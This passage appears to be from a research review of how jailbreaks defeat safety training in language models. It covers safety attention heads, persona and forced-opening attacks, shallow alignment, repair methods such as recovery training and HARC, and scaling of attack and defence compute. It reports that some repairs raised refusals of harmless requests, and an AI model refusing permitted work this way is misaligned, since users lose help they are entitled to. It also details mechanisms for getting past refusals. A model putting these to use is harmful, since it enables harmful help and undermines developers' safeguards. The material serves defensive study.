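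The labels explain little by themselves because the researchers assigned them according to each head's effect on the attack. To find out what the safety heads do, they asked the models to accept harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, so a model had to recognise harm to know when to accept. Switching off the safety heads in Llama 2 cut its detection of harmful requests from 89% to 52%. In Qwen2.5, switching them off made no difference, but amplifying them cut detection from 97% to 45%, apparently because the model refused when it should have accepted.

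In Llama 2, the heads that oppose continuation help the model recognise harm, while in Qwen2.5 they mainly help it refuse. The same attack may therefore exploit different weaknesses in different models. Calling all of these heads "safety heads" obscures the distinction between perception and policy.

The team also combined the two kinds of head into a defence. At each token, it adjusts the model's scores for possible next tokens, z:

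adjusted z = normal z + α × (z with safety heads amplified − z with continuation heads amplified)

The attack's success rate on the same test set fell from 58% to 10% in Llama 2 and from 68% to 7% in Qwen2.5. The same intervention on randomly chosen heads barely lowered the rate, which supports the claim that these particular heads matter. But the models wrote only 32 tokens per reply, so the experiment shows how replies begin and gives little evidence about whether a model would have given a complete harmful answer.

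### Harm signals that survive an attack

If an attack defeats refusal without erasing the model's representation of harm, some attention heads should still signal harm when the attack succeeds. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for such heads in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. They started with about 10,000 attack attempts of several kinds and kept only those where the model refused the plain request but complied under attack. This left 176 pairs of plain and attack prompts for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2.

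About 20 attention heads in each model, most of them in early layers, contributed less to refusal under attack than they did for the plain request. Another 17 to 19 heads, mainly in middle layers, contributed more. Suppressing eight of the weakened heads made Llama 3 comply with 95% of the harmful requests it had refused, whereas suppressing 21 random heads made it comply with 4%. The researchers describe this as one sufficient route to compliance and note that real attacks may also use others.

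They then calculated how much each token contributed. The harmful request affected both groups of heads about equally. The difference came from the text the attacker had wrapped around it, which pushed the vulnerable heads down and the resistant heads up. This complicates the idea that harm signals survive the attack, because the resistant heads may be responding partly to suspicious wording in the attack and not to the original harm.

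The surviving signal was also weaker overall. In Llama 2, average activity in the middle layers was 0.397 for plain harmful requests and 0.222 during successful attacks. Suppressing the resistant heads lowered the attack figure only to 0.181, so most of the remaining activity came from elsewhere.

The remaining activity could still be used to detect harmful prompts. Yin and colleagues built a detector that uses a wide range of these signals and compared it with the model's own refusals on ten test sets. They measured both by F1 score, which penalises missed harmful prompts and false alarms (1 is perfect). Refusals scored 0.47 for Gemma 2B and 0.66 for Llama 2, while the detector scored 0.85 and 0.75. The models' hidden states evidently contained information about harm that their refusals didn't use. This counts against explaining the failures by perception alone, but it fits both a weak link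 between recognising harm and refusing, and a model that gives harm too little weight.

### Keeping the Assistant in character

The edits described so far mostly switch refusal on or off. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) changed the character that the model plays, which is broader than refusal. They asked three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, to play 275 roles, and averaged the models' hidden states as they answered in character. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour. This gave a direction that runs from theatrical characters, such as ghosts and bards, towards the ordinary Assistant.

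They then used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that ask the model to adopt a persona likely to help with something harmful. These worked 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Pushing the hidden states towards the Assistant substantially reduced harmful replies.

After the edit, the models usually gave a harmless answer instead of refusing. For example, a persona prompt had led Llama 3.3 70B to suggest vandalism and cyberattacks against polluting businesses, but after the edit it suggested boycotts and reporting the businesses to regulators. If the edit had only reactivated a habit of refusing, we would expect the model to refuse. The result fits better with the persona version of the values account, described by Marks and colleagues, in which the jailbreak changes whose aims shape the reply. However, some of the test questions had obvious harmless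 answers, and a request for a weapon recipe would leave less room for one.

Constant pushing can also damage ordinary replies, so the researchers developed a gentler method called activation capping. It acts only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant:

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the hidden state, v is the Assistant direction and τ is the lowest score allowed. Suppose v is (0.8, 0.6) and τ is 2. A state of (1, −1) scores 0.2, which is 1.8 too low, so the method adds 1.8 × v and moves it to (2.44, 0.08), which scores 2. It leaves a state that scores 3 unchanged. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% in the two models tested, without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

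A model can move far from the Assistant without taking on bad aims. When the researchers put models into many different roles and asked them harmful questions, distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers, at 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the Assistant role seems to remove a protection, and how harmful the answers then are depends on the new character.

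### Conflicting values or conflicting habits?

Deng and colleagues describe a competition between continuing and refusing, and Kwon describes the harm signal as overpowered. These descriptions could fit a competition between two learned habits as well as the conflict of values they suggest. For example, a person can type an old password by reflex without having decided that it is better than the new one.

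The outcome of a conflict between values should depend on what is at stake, so more serious harms should be harder to outweigh, and rewording the prompt shouldn't matter much if the reasons stay the same. A conflict between habits should depend more on the form of the text, such as its position or opening words.

By this standard, the evidence from forced openings and continuation cues mostly points to habits. Moving a phrase to the other side of a marker gives the model no new reason to help, although it might make the model mistake the phrase for its own words, which would be a failure of perception. The base model had the same tendency to continue, even though it had not been trained to be helpful or harmless. The finding that harm readings predicted refusals under a weaker opening seems to support an explanation based on values, but Kwon didn't separate how severe each harm was from how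 clearly the model recognised it.

A better test would look beyond refusals. In the toy formula, no set of refusals can separate a low weight on avoiding harm (w) from a weak link to refusal (g). But a real concern about harm should also affect choices where refusing isn't an option. Suppose a builder asks which of two demolition plans to use, and one would put passers-by in danger. The model's choice might follow a similar formula with its own link, g₂, and its own opposing pull, d₂:

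log-odds of choosing the safer plan = g₂ × w × s − d₂

With g₂ at 1, d₂ at 3 and the earlier values of s = 0.95 and w = 10, the model picks the safer plan 99.8% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers w to 2.1, that falls to 27%. If it lowers only g, the link to refusal, the model refuses harmful requests just as rarely but still picks the safer plan 99.8% of the time. Researchers could run the same comparison after editing hidden states. An edit that restores refusals but doesn't change which plan the model picks has probably acted on a habit.

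Some indirect evidence comes from preliminary tests by Arditi and colleagues, in which erasing the refusal direction didn't seem to change a model's personality or its behaviour outside refusal. This suggests that the direction controls a fairly narrow habit. The Assistant direction affects much more, including how a model describes itself and what kind of help it offers. The two edits may therefore act on different causes of jailbreaks. Persona attacks may depend more on the character's aims, while forced openings may depend more on the habit of continuing a text. Neither team tested how its edit changes choices about harm when the model can't refuse.

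## Training studies: which repairs work and what they show

Training changes a model's weights, while editing hidden states changes its behavior for only one reply. Researchers can therefore use training to test an explanation of jailbreaks more thoroughly, by repairing the suspected fault and seeing whether attacks stop working. If attacks then fail, the fault probably mattered, unless the repair also changed something else.

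A repair can work without correcting the fault that caused the jailbreak, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Almost any safety training gives a model more practice at refusing, which could make up for a fault elsewhere. The best check is to compare the repaired model with a control, a copy that gets the same extra training without the part aimed at the fault. It also helps to measure whether the training changed the signal it targeted and whether the model now refuses more innocent requests. A failed repair is weaker evidence, because the training may have gone badly.

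### How deep safety training goes

The best-known repair targets shallow safety alignment, where safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then gave a safety-trained model and its base model each request with part of its answer, and compared the two models' predictions for the next token.

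Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. At position k in the answer it is:

KL = sum over all tokens t of P_safe(t) × ln(P_safe(t) / P_base(t))

Here P_safe and P_base are the two models' probabilities for token t, given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next token can only begin a refusal or carry on with the harmful answer:

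| Position in the reply | Base model refuses | Safety-trained model refuses | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st token | 10% | 99% | 2.22 |
| 20th token | 3% | 6% | 0.01 |

The first figure is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.90). At the 20th token, the safety-trained model is still twice as likely as the base model to stop complying, but both will almost certainly continue.

In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, which helps explain why forced openings work. When the researchers started Llama 2's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, the model gave harmful help 42% of the time, rising to 57% with 40 tokens.

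The reverse also held for the base version of Llama 2, which has no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to between 2% and 16% when its reply had to start with a refusal phrase, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore look fairly safe if training teaches it little more than how to begin a refusal.

Retraining attacks support the same conclusion, though they aren't jailbreaks. Training Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%, and its predictions for the early tokens changed most. Repeating the attack with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, much stronger for the first five tokens than for the rest, raised the rate only to 4.6%. With the weak penalty on every token, the rate reached 86.2%, so the stronger penalty on the first five tokens prevented most of the increase.

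The KL measurements are consistent with a narrow habit of refusing, but also with the mixture that Wolf and colleagues analysed, which would grow more like its badly behaved component as a harmful answer continued. Training the model to behave differently at later tokens is a more direct test.

### Why ordinary training stays shallow

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the examples used in training. People who write example refusals put the refusal first, and have no reason to write half of a harmful answer and then change course. Preference training scores the model's own replies. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely starts a harmful answer, so training rarely penalizes it for finishing one.

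A model can refuse almost any harmful request with the same opening words. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, found that all of Llama 2's refusals of 50 harmful requests began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill". They add that the penalty for moving away from the starting model during training favours a small change at the beginning of the reply over a larger one throughout.

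The later tokens of a refusal also change the model less during training. Standard training on examples raises each token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2%, this factor is 0.98. If it gives a later word 95%, because the sentence has become predictable, the factor is only 0.05.

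In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove that if the base model becomes almost certain how a reply will continue, the training signal almost vanishes after the first few tokens. Real models are less certain. In the two Llama models they measured, the average probability of the next token rose sharply at first and then levelled off at around 0.5, so later tokens still provided some training signal.

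None of these explanations requires the model to misread harm or give it little weight, so they support the policy account, at least as a description of how training could produce the fault.

### Teaching a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues tried to make the safeguard deeper by training Llama 2 7B further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the example answer was an immediate refusal, and the rest of the time it began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched abruptly to a refusal. They also mixed in harmless requests, paired with the model's original answers, to keep the model useful.

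| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized string, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized string, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Worst of many sampled replies, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Worst of many sampled replies, third test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

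As intended, the training raised the KL divergence at later positions in harmful answers. The model lost little usefulness. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training.

The results for forced openings are the best evidence that shallowness was the problem, because more practice at refusing from the first word shouldn't help much when the attacker has already written the first 40 tokens. The other results are harder to interpret, since half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals. A copy trained only on those refusals would have been a better control than the original model the study used.

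The forced openings in these tests were also no longer than those in training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) took a version of Gemma 2 9B that had received this kind of training and tested it with openings of 500 tokens. It switched to a refusal in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set, while the original Gemma almost never did. The protection carried over to longer openings but weakened as they got longer.

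Zhang and colleagues also found a way to restore refusals without any training. They paused a harmful reply and inserted the markers that normally introduce a new reply. Without the inserted markers, Claude Sonnet 4 switched to refusing less than 25% of the time after a harmful opening of 100 tokens, but with them it did so more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. In open models, a simple probe at the inserted markers distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy.

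These models had the information they needed and could already refuse, but the refusal depended on being at the start of a reply. A failure to perceive the harm or give it enough weight does not easily explain this, because the markers add no information about the harm and no reason to avoid it. The markers may work partly by interrupting the model's tendency to continue its own text.

### Training the harm and refusal signals together

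Recovery training changes what a model writes and leaves the hidden states to adjust. *HARC* acts on the hidden states directly. For each harmful training request, it measures how closely they match the harm direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction at the markers before the reply. It then trains the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = max(0, 0.5 − harm signal) + max(0, 0.5 − refusal signal)

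For harmless requests, the training pushes both signals down to zero or below. It applies the same rules to the first 32 tokens of the reply, in case the model detects the harm only after it starts writing. The method also trains on ordinary refusal examples and penalises changes to the model's answers to harmless requests.

Suppose a harmful request has a harm signal of 0.5 and a refusal signal of 0.1. The loss is 0.4, all from the weak refusal signal. If the harm signal is −0.1 and the refusal signal is 0.5, the loss is 0.6, all from the failure to recognise harm. The formula therefore trains both signals and can repair perception as well as policy, but it doesn't make either signal depend on the other, despite the word "coupling" in the method's name. However, the harm and refusal directions did become more alike in the layers it trained.

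*HARC* added the parts of the method one at a time, providing the control that recovery training lacked. The table gives average harm scores under PAIR, persuasive rewording and the coding attack. Needless refusals are the share of harmless requests that the model refused in XSTest, a test of overcautious behaviour.

| Training | Harm score, Llama 3.1 8B | Needless refusals | Harm score, Qwen2.5 7B | Needless refusals |
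|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 10.9% | 0.63 | 9.1% |
| Ordinary refusal examples | 0.18 | 23.9% | 0.31 | 33.9% |
| Plus penalty for changing harmless answers | 0.23 | 6.5% | 0.40 | 9.6% |
| Plus harm and refusal signals (full method) | 0.12 | 3.5% | 0.17 | 2.6% |

The paper calls the harm scores "attack success rates", but its appendix defines them as average ratings from a judge, converted from a scale of 1 to 5, so a score of 0.49 doesn't mean that 49% of attempts worked.

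Ordinary refusal examples produced most of the improvement but also many more needless refusals. The penalty removed that increase, along with some of the improvement. Adding the two signals then cut the remaining harm scores by about half and reduced needless refusals further. This is good evidence that the signals matter, because training that only made the model more likely to refuse in general would have increased needless refusals.

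It is less clear which signal mattered. PAIR originally pushed Llama's harm signal below zero, so strengthening the link between recognising harm and refusing shouldn't have helped at that stage. Yet training only the signals in the prompt cut PAIR's harm score from 0.47 to 0.08. After the full training, PAIR prompts also produced a strong harm signal, so the repair seems to have worked against this attack at least partly by improving perception.

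The coding attack shows the method's main weakness. Training on ordinary refusal examples made Llama more vulnerable to it, raising the harm score from 0.35 to 0.46. The full method lowered the score only to 0.29. According to *HARC*, the attack leaves too little of either signal for the training to strengthen. If so, developers would first have to teach the model to recognise harm in code.

The repair didn't always keep needless refusals low in larger models. In Llama 3.1 70B, the average harm score over four attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.06, but needless refusals on a second test rose from 2% to 7%. In Qwen2.5 72B, the harm score fell from 0.52 to 0.15, and needless refusals on that test rose from 3% to 15%. Anyone with the weights can also undo the repair by retraining the model on about 160 harmful examples.

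### Deciding before replying

If the start of a reply has so much influence, developers could use it to protect the model. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) proposed this. Its model first writes a line about what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply.

In one study, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B were trained on conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages, mixed with an equal number of harmless conversations. One version of the training rewards the model if its final decision matches the conversation's known type, attack or harmless. Another uses a separate model to judge the reply, and also lets the model being trained redirect the user to something safe.

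With the first reward, the average share of safe replies across five test sets rose from 60% to 90% for Llama and from 46% to 93% for Qwen. Asking the models for the same format without any training raised the shares to only 66% and 72%. The trained models did worst on jailbreaks written by people, where Llama gave safe replies 59% of the time and Qwen 75%.

The team then retrained Llama with the second reward, leaving out parts of the format. Removing the decision line lowered safety on every test set, and on the human-written jailbreaks the model became less safe than the original. Removing the assessment did much less damage. A written account of the danger therefore wasn't enough to protect the model, which is consistent with the behaviour of the reasoning models that recognised a risk and complied anyway.

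This counts against a simple perception account but doesn't settle whether the fault lies in values or policy. A decision line might work by connecting recognition to refusal, or by making the model resolve a conflict between helping and avoiding harm before it starts to help.

In another test, the researchers wrote the models' decisions for them. When they wrote "refuse", even the untrained models replied safely every time. When they wrote "comply", the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained ones stayed far safer. Training had therefore also made the models less likely to give harmful help after a decision to comply, even though the reward checked only the decision and whether a reply followed it.

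The repair remains shallow in one sense, because the KL divergence between the trained and untrained models was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision, but faded during the reply. By contrast, *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high divergence throughout its safety examples. When Ma and colleagues forced a refusal decision and then supplied the start of a harmful answer, the protection wore off gradually in Llama and much faster in Qwen.

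The training also made both models refuse many more harmless requests. On XSTest, these refusals rose from 10% to 20% for Llama and from 7% to 26% for Qwen. On a second test of harmless requests, both models refused more than half after training.

### Comparing repairs for perception, values and policy

If jailbreaks are failures of perception, models should be trained on a wider range of disguised requests. If they are failures of values, models should be trained to give avoiding harm a higher priority. Ma and colleagues trained every method on the same attack conversations, so their results allow a rough comparison of these two repairs with their own. In the table, "safe" is the average over their five test sets, and needless refusals are measured on XSTest.

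| Training | Llama: safe | Llama: needless refusals | Qwen: safe | Qwen: needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 46% | 7% |
| Copy safe replies to disguised requests | 76% | 14% | 60% | 18% |
| Prefer safe replies to unsafe ones | 69% | 10% | 80% | 26% |
| Decide before replying | 90% | 20% | 93% | 26% |

Widening the training coverage and changing the model's preferences both helped, but less than having the model make an explicit decision. We can't use this comparison to rank the three faults, because each method repairs more than one. For example, training a model to copy safe replies to disguised requests teaches it both to recognise the requests and to refuse them. A repair aimed more narrowly at perception would teach it to label the requests correctly without training it how to reply.

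Preference training is the closest of these to a values repair. In *HARC*, it cut Llama's average harm score over four attacks from 0.43 to 0.07 but raised needless refusals from 11% to 49%, a side effect the toy formula predicts when avoiding harm gets more weight. Both changes were smaller on Qwen. However, a model can also learn to prefer safe replies by strengthening a habit of refusing, and distinguishing that from a change in values would take a test like the choice between demolition plans.

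One failed repair seems to count against the policy account. Ding and colleagues' method rewards a model for replies that agree with its own judgments of harm. This should strengthen the link from recognition to refusal, but in Ma and colleagues' tests it raised the share of safe replies by only one or two percentage points. Attacks spread over several messages may keep the model from recognizing the harm, in which case strengthening that link wouldn't help.

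The training settings may also have been wrong. Preference training had no visible effect on Qwen until the researchers raised the learning rate and trained for longer. If they had stopped earlier, they could easily have concluded that changing a model's preferences doesn't help.

### Attackers who adapt to the repair

A repair can stop known attacks without removing the fault that lets them work. Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and looks for a way around it, are a harder test.

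Of these repairs, recovery training has had the most tests of this kind. Qi and colleagues searched for new attack strings against the repaired Llama 2, and the strings still worked 18% to 19% of the time. The search was only partly adaptive because it still aimed for a compliant opening, which the repair had made less useful to an attacker. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that future adaptive attacks might succeed. The 500-token openings more clearly targeted the repair's weak point and got past the repair in roughly half of cases.

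Lyu and colleagues showed that a short harmful passage inserted partway through a refusal can make the rest of the reply harmful, even after the model has been refusing for some time. A model therefore has to be able to stop producing harmful content at any point in its reply, not just within a certain distance of the start. Training on the most damaging of several random insertions made models more resistant to this attack. Both this attack and forced openings require control over the model's reply, which people running open models have but ordinary chat users usually don't.

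Ma and colleagues replayed scripted attacks, so the attacker couldn't respond to the model's refusals. They did target the defence with forced decisions and harmful openings, but these too require control over the model's reply. These tests don't show how the model would fare against a user who knows about the decision line and adjusts each message to get the decision they want.

*HARC* didn't test adaptive attacks either. Someone who knew how the repair worked could look for prompts that produce neither a harm signal nor a refusal signal. The coding attack already comes close to this, although its designers weren't trying to get around the repair.

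## Scaling studies: model size, attacker strength and retained ability

A repair protects one model against the attacks its developers thought to test, but developers keep releasing more capable models, and attackers can use those models to devise new attacks. On the perception account, greater capability should make jailbreaks harder. It should make them easier on the policy account if refusal training falls behind, and make no difference on the values account. Scaling studies can test these predictions, but the results depend on what the researchers scale up.

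### Four things called scale

The word "scale" covers at least four quantities, which often grow together:

| Kind of scale | Usual measure | Likely effect in the toy formula |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Number of weights in the model | None directly, only through capability |
| General capability | Scores on exam-style tests | Raises perceived harm (s) in disguised requests, but may lower g if refusal training doesn't cover new abilities |
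| Safety-training effort | Training examples or computing power | Raises w or g, and sometimes s |
| Attacker resources | Attempts, computing power, or the attacker's own ability | Lowers s or g, or raises the pull towards complying (d) |

A trend across models rarely isolates one cause. A developer's largest model usually has more parameters and is more capable than its smallest, and the two may also have had different safety training. A new model can also be more capable than an old one several times its size. The time a model spends reasoning before it replies is another kind of scale, but it can vary within a single model.

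### Larger models without safety training

Parameter count is the easiest of the four to study separately, because some developers release similar models in many sizes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) used ten sizes of Pythia, an open family of models all trained on the same text. They range from fewer than 15 million to about 12 billion parameters. The study also used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

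Most of the tests used classifiers, made by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels. Each classifier was trained on one task, such as spotting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, or deciding which of two words was longer. The attacks added a short, mostly meaningless string to the end of the text. An attack succeeded if the model labelled the text correctly without the string and incorrectly with it.

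Larger Pythia models often resisted attacks better, but not always. On film reviews, an attack based on automated search fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, the same attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on word length. For the Qwen2.5 classifiers, size seemed to help on film reviews and on judging which of two chatbot conversations was less harmful, but not on spam.

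These classifiers only label text. They can't refuse and have no competing aim of being helpful, so their mistakes most resemble failures of perception. The results therefore count against a simple version of the perception account's prediction, that a model that reads better is always harder to fool. In their worst training runs, the largest Pythia model labelled 96% of unaltered word-length examples correctly and the smallest 88%, but the largest was no harder to fool with text altered to cause a mistake.

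### Larger models with safety training

Howe and colleagues also attacked the safety-trained chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests. Each larger model resisted better than the next smaller one. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from each safety-training example, which would explain why size helped more here than in the classifiers.

The researchers tested jailbreaks on each model using only requests it had refused when asked plainly. The smallest model refused about 56% of the plain requests and the largest refused 98%, so the smallest model's test set probably left out the requests it was worst at recognising as harmful. That should have made it look more robust than it was, so the real difference in robustness between the small and large models may be bigger than the measured one.

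The relationship between size and resistance is less clear for other attacks. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven open models and found a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success, where −1 would mean that a larger model always resisted better. With so few models, a correlation that strong could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time against a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 17% to 18% against two Llama models with 8 billion, and 62% against a Mistral model with 7 billion, so the developer mattered more than the difference in size among these models.

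*JailBound* (2026) found that a middle-sized model was the most vulnerable in each of three families. In Qwen2.5, it was the model with 14 billion parameters, the size that had resisted best in the test by Howe and colleagues. The ranking of models within a family can therefore depend on the attack.

Vulnerability could peak at intermediate model sizes if size has two effects. A small model may fail to give harmful help because it can't understand the prompt or doesn't know the answer, as when GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand encoded requests. A large model may understand the prompt and refuse. The most vulnerable model would then be capable enough to help but not robust enough to refuse. This would reconcile the perception and policy predictions, since each would describe a different part of the size range. However, *JailBound* attributes the pattern more generally to the interaction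 of scale, architecture and alignment.

### Reward models

Reward models, which score responses during preference training, also don't necessarily become more robust as they get larger. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested three reward models from one series, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The developer had trained them on 26 million pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as better.

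In three of the attacks, the researchers edited a bad response until the reward model scored it above a good one, or until they reached 512 rounds of edits. In the fourth, they added an unrelated sentence to a good response and checked whether its score went up. The table shows how often each attack worked.

| Attack | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and misplaced words | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
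| Token swaps guided by the model's weights | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Swaps for plausible words | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| An unrelated sentence | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The middle-sized model was the hardest to fool with edits, while the largest was the most easily fooled by an unrelated sentence. These results show that a bigger reward model isn't automatically more robust, but three models are too few to establish a scaling curve, and the differences could come from chance variation in training.

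A reward model doesn't refuse requests, so this is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. It still matters for safety training, because preference training reinforces any responses that the reward model overrates. If larger reward models don't reliably judge altered text better, developers can't count on scaling them up to improve the training signal. A model trained on a faulty signal could learn the wrong priority or a narrow habit, so the reward model's error could later look like a failure of values or policy in the trained model.

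### More computing power for attack and defence

The trends were much smoother when Howe and colleagues scaled up the attack. Success rose steadily with the computing power that the attacker spent, and they describe the relationship with a formula equivalent to this one:

odds of success = c × (attack compute)^a

Here c reflects how easy the model is to attack, and a reflects how quickly the odds of success rise as the attacker uses more computing power. If a were 0.5, an invented figure, using 100 times as much computing power would multiply the odds of success by 10. An attack that works 1% of the time would work about 9% of the time after one hundredfold increase and about 50% after a second.

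A low success rate in a test may mean only that the testers stopped early. Tamber and colleagues showed this with a search model they had trained to withstand typos and similar edits. When the attacker's search was limited, the training seemed to cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 9%. When that search was longer and wider, the rate was nearly 100% without the training and 78% with it.

Defenders can also use more compute. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model, add the altered examples to its training data with the correct labels, train it further and repeat. When Howe and colleagues did this with their classifiers, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size.

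Larger models needed fewer rounds of safety training to reach a given level of robustness, but each round used so much more computing power that they needed more overall. Size therefore makes safety training more efficient when examples are scarcer than computing power, but not when computing power is scarcer. Models that began with an advantage kept it, but training didn't widen it.

The researchers also tested the models with the attack string in a different position from the one used in training. When the string was near the end of the text, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it was at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. This resembles the narrow habit described in the policy account, although these classifiers were labelling text and had no refusals to learn. Training carried over to slightly unfamiliar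 attacks better in larger models, but they still needed training on a wider range of attacks.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Howe and colleagues then compared the two kinds of spending. For each model size, they estimated how much computing power an attacker would need to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results roughly followed lines with slopes below 1. In other words:

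attack compute needed = K × (defence compute)^m, with m below 1

Suppose m is 0.6, again an invented value. If the defender spends 10 times as much on training, the attacker has to spend only about 4 times as much to keep the same success rate. If the defender spends 1,000 times as much, the attacker has to spend about 63 times as much. On this measure, attackers gained more from extra spending than defenders did at every model size tested.

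Larger models moved the lines in the defender's favour, corresponding to a higher K. If this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. But this forecast extrapolates from models with at most 12 billion parameters, trained on simple labelling tasks. The slopes were also worse for the defender when the attacker used a method that the training hadn't covered.

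The attack and defense figures aren't directly comparable either. The defender does the training once, and it protects the model from everyone. The attack figure covers a single input, so someone who wants help with a thousand requests might have to repeat the attack a thousand times. A slope below 1 therefore doesn't mean that attackers will win in practice, though a universal jailbreak would remove much of their disadvantage because they could reuse it.

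These failures don't depend on the model having the wrong values, because the classifiers had no conflicting aims to resolve and still became easier to fool as attackers used more resources. So even if developers got a chatbot's priorities right, an attacker with enough resources might still make it misread a request. The results also partly clarify the effect of capability on gibberish attacks, which Pfau called "less clear". Size alone had a mixed effect on these attacks, but models of every size resisted them better after training on examples of them.

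### Attackers that are also language models

Many automated attacks, such as PAIR, use one language model against another, so the attacking model's ability matters as well as the amount of computing power. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with 29 target models that included closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

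The attackers were open models that the researchers had retrained not to refuse, because a safety-trained model often won't help attack another model. Each attacker used up to four published methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries per request. One harmful answer counted as a success. The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

More capable models were better attackers. Their average success across targets rose almost linearly with their exam scores (rank correlation above 0.84). More capable targets were also harder to jailbreak. Success fell gradually as a target's score approached the strongest attacker's, then sharply once the target scored higher.

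Attackers' success was most closely related to their scores in social-science subjects such as psychology, and less closely to those in science and technology. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers draw on psychological insight and persuasion. This is a guess, because the exam doesn't test persuasion directly and models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others.

Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores predicted, which suggests that safety-training effort can matter independently of capability. Three of them were Llama 2 models, which were known for refusing innocent requests, so some of their robustness may have come from general caution, like a high w in the toy formula. The fourth, Llama 3 8B, seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend.

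The perception account predicts a result like this. An attacker has to write a convincing disguise and the target has to see through it, so the outcome should depend on which of them is more capable. But a stronger attacker could also be better at creating the conflict between aims that the values account requires. More capable targets are also often newer, so they may have had better safety training.

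The researchers could help separate these explanations by asking each target, in a separate query, whether the successful prompts were harmful. If the attacks worked by hiding harm, a target should miss the harm more often as the attacker's advantage grows. If they worked by strengthening the target's tendency to comply, it should recognise the harm about equally well regardless of which attacker wrote the prompt.

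Greater capability didn't make targets easier to jailbreak, which looks worse for the policy account. But the attacks mostly used persuasion, role-play and rewording in ordinary language, which even fairly weak models can read. The experiment therefore didn't really test what happens when a model gains the ability to understand new kinds of input.

### Why a safer-looking model may be no safer

The finding about targets is easy to misread as a promise that jailbreaks will disappear as models improve. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a formula that shows why that depends on the attacker:

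gap = log-odds of the attacker's exam score − log-odds of the target's exam score

log-odds of attack success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The numbers 1.73 and −0.79 come from the median trend across the targets, excluding the four early Llama models. When attacker and target have the same score, the gap is zero and the formula gives a success rate of 31%.

Suppose the attacker and the target both score 60%, and then only the target improves, to 80%. The log-odds of 60% are 0.41 and those of 80% are 1.39, so the gap between attacker and target is 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98. The log-odds of a successful attack are then 1.73 × −0.98 − 0.79, or about −2.49, which gives a success rate of 8%. The table extends the calculation to other scores and to cases where the attacker improves.

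| New score | Only the target improves | Both improve equally | Only the attacker improves |
|---|---|---|---|
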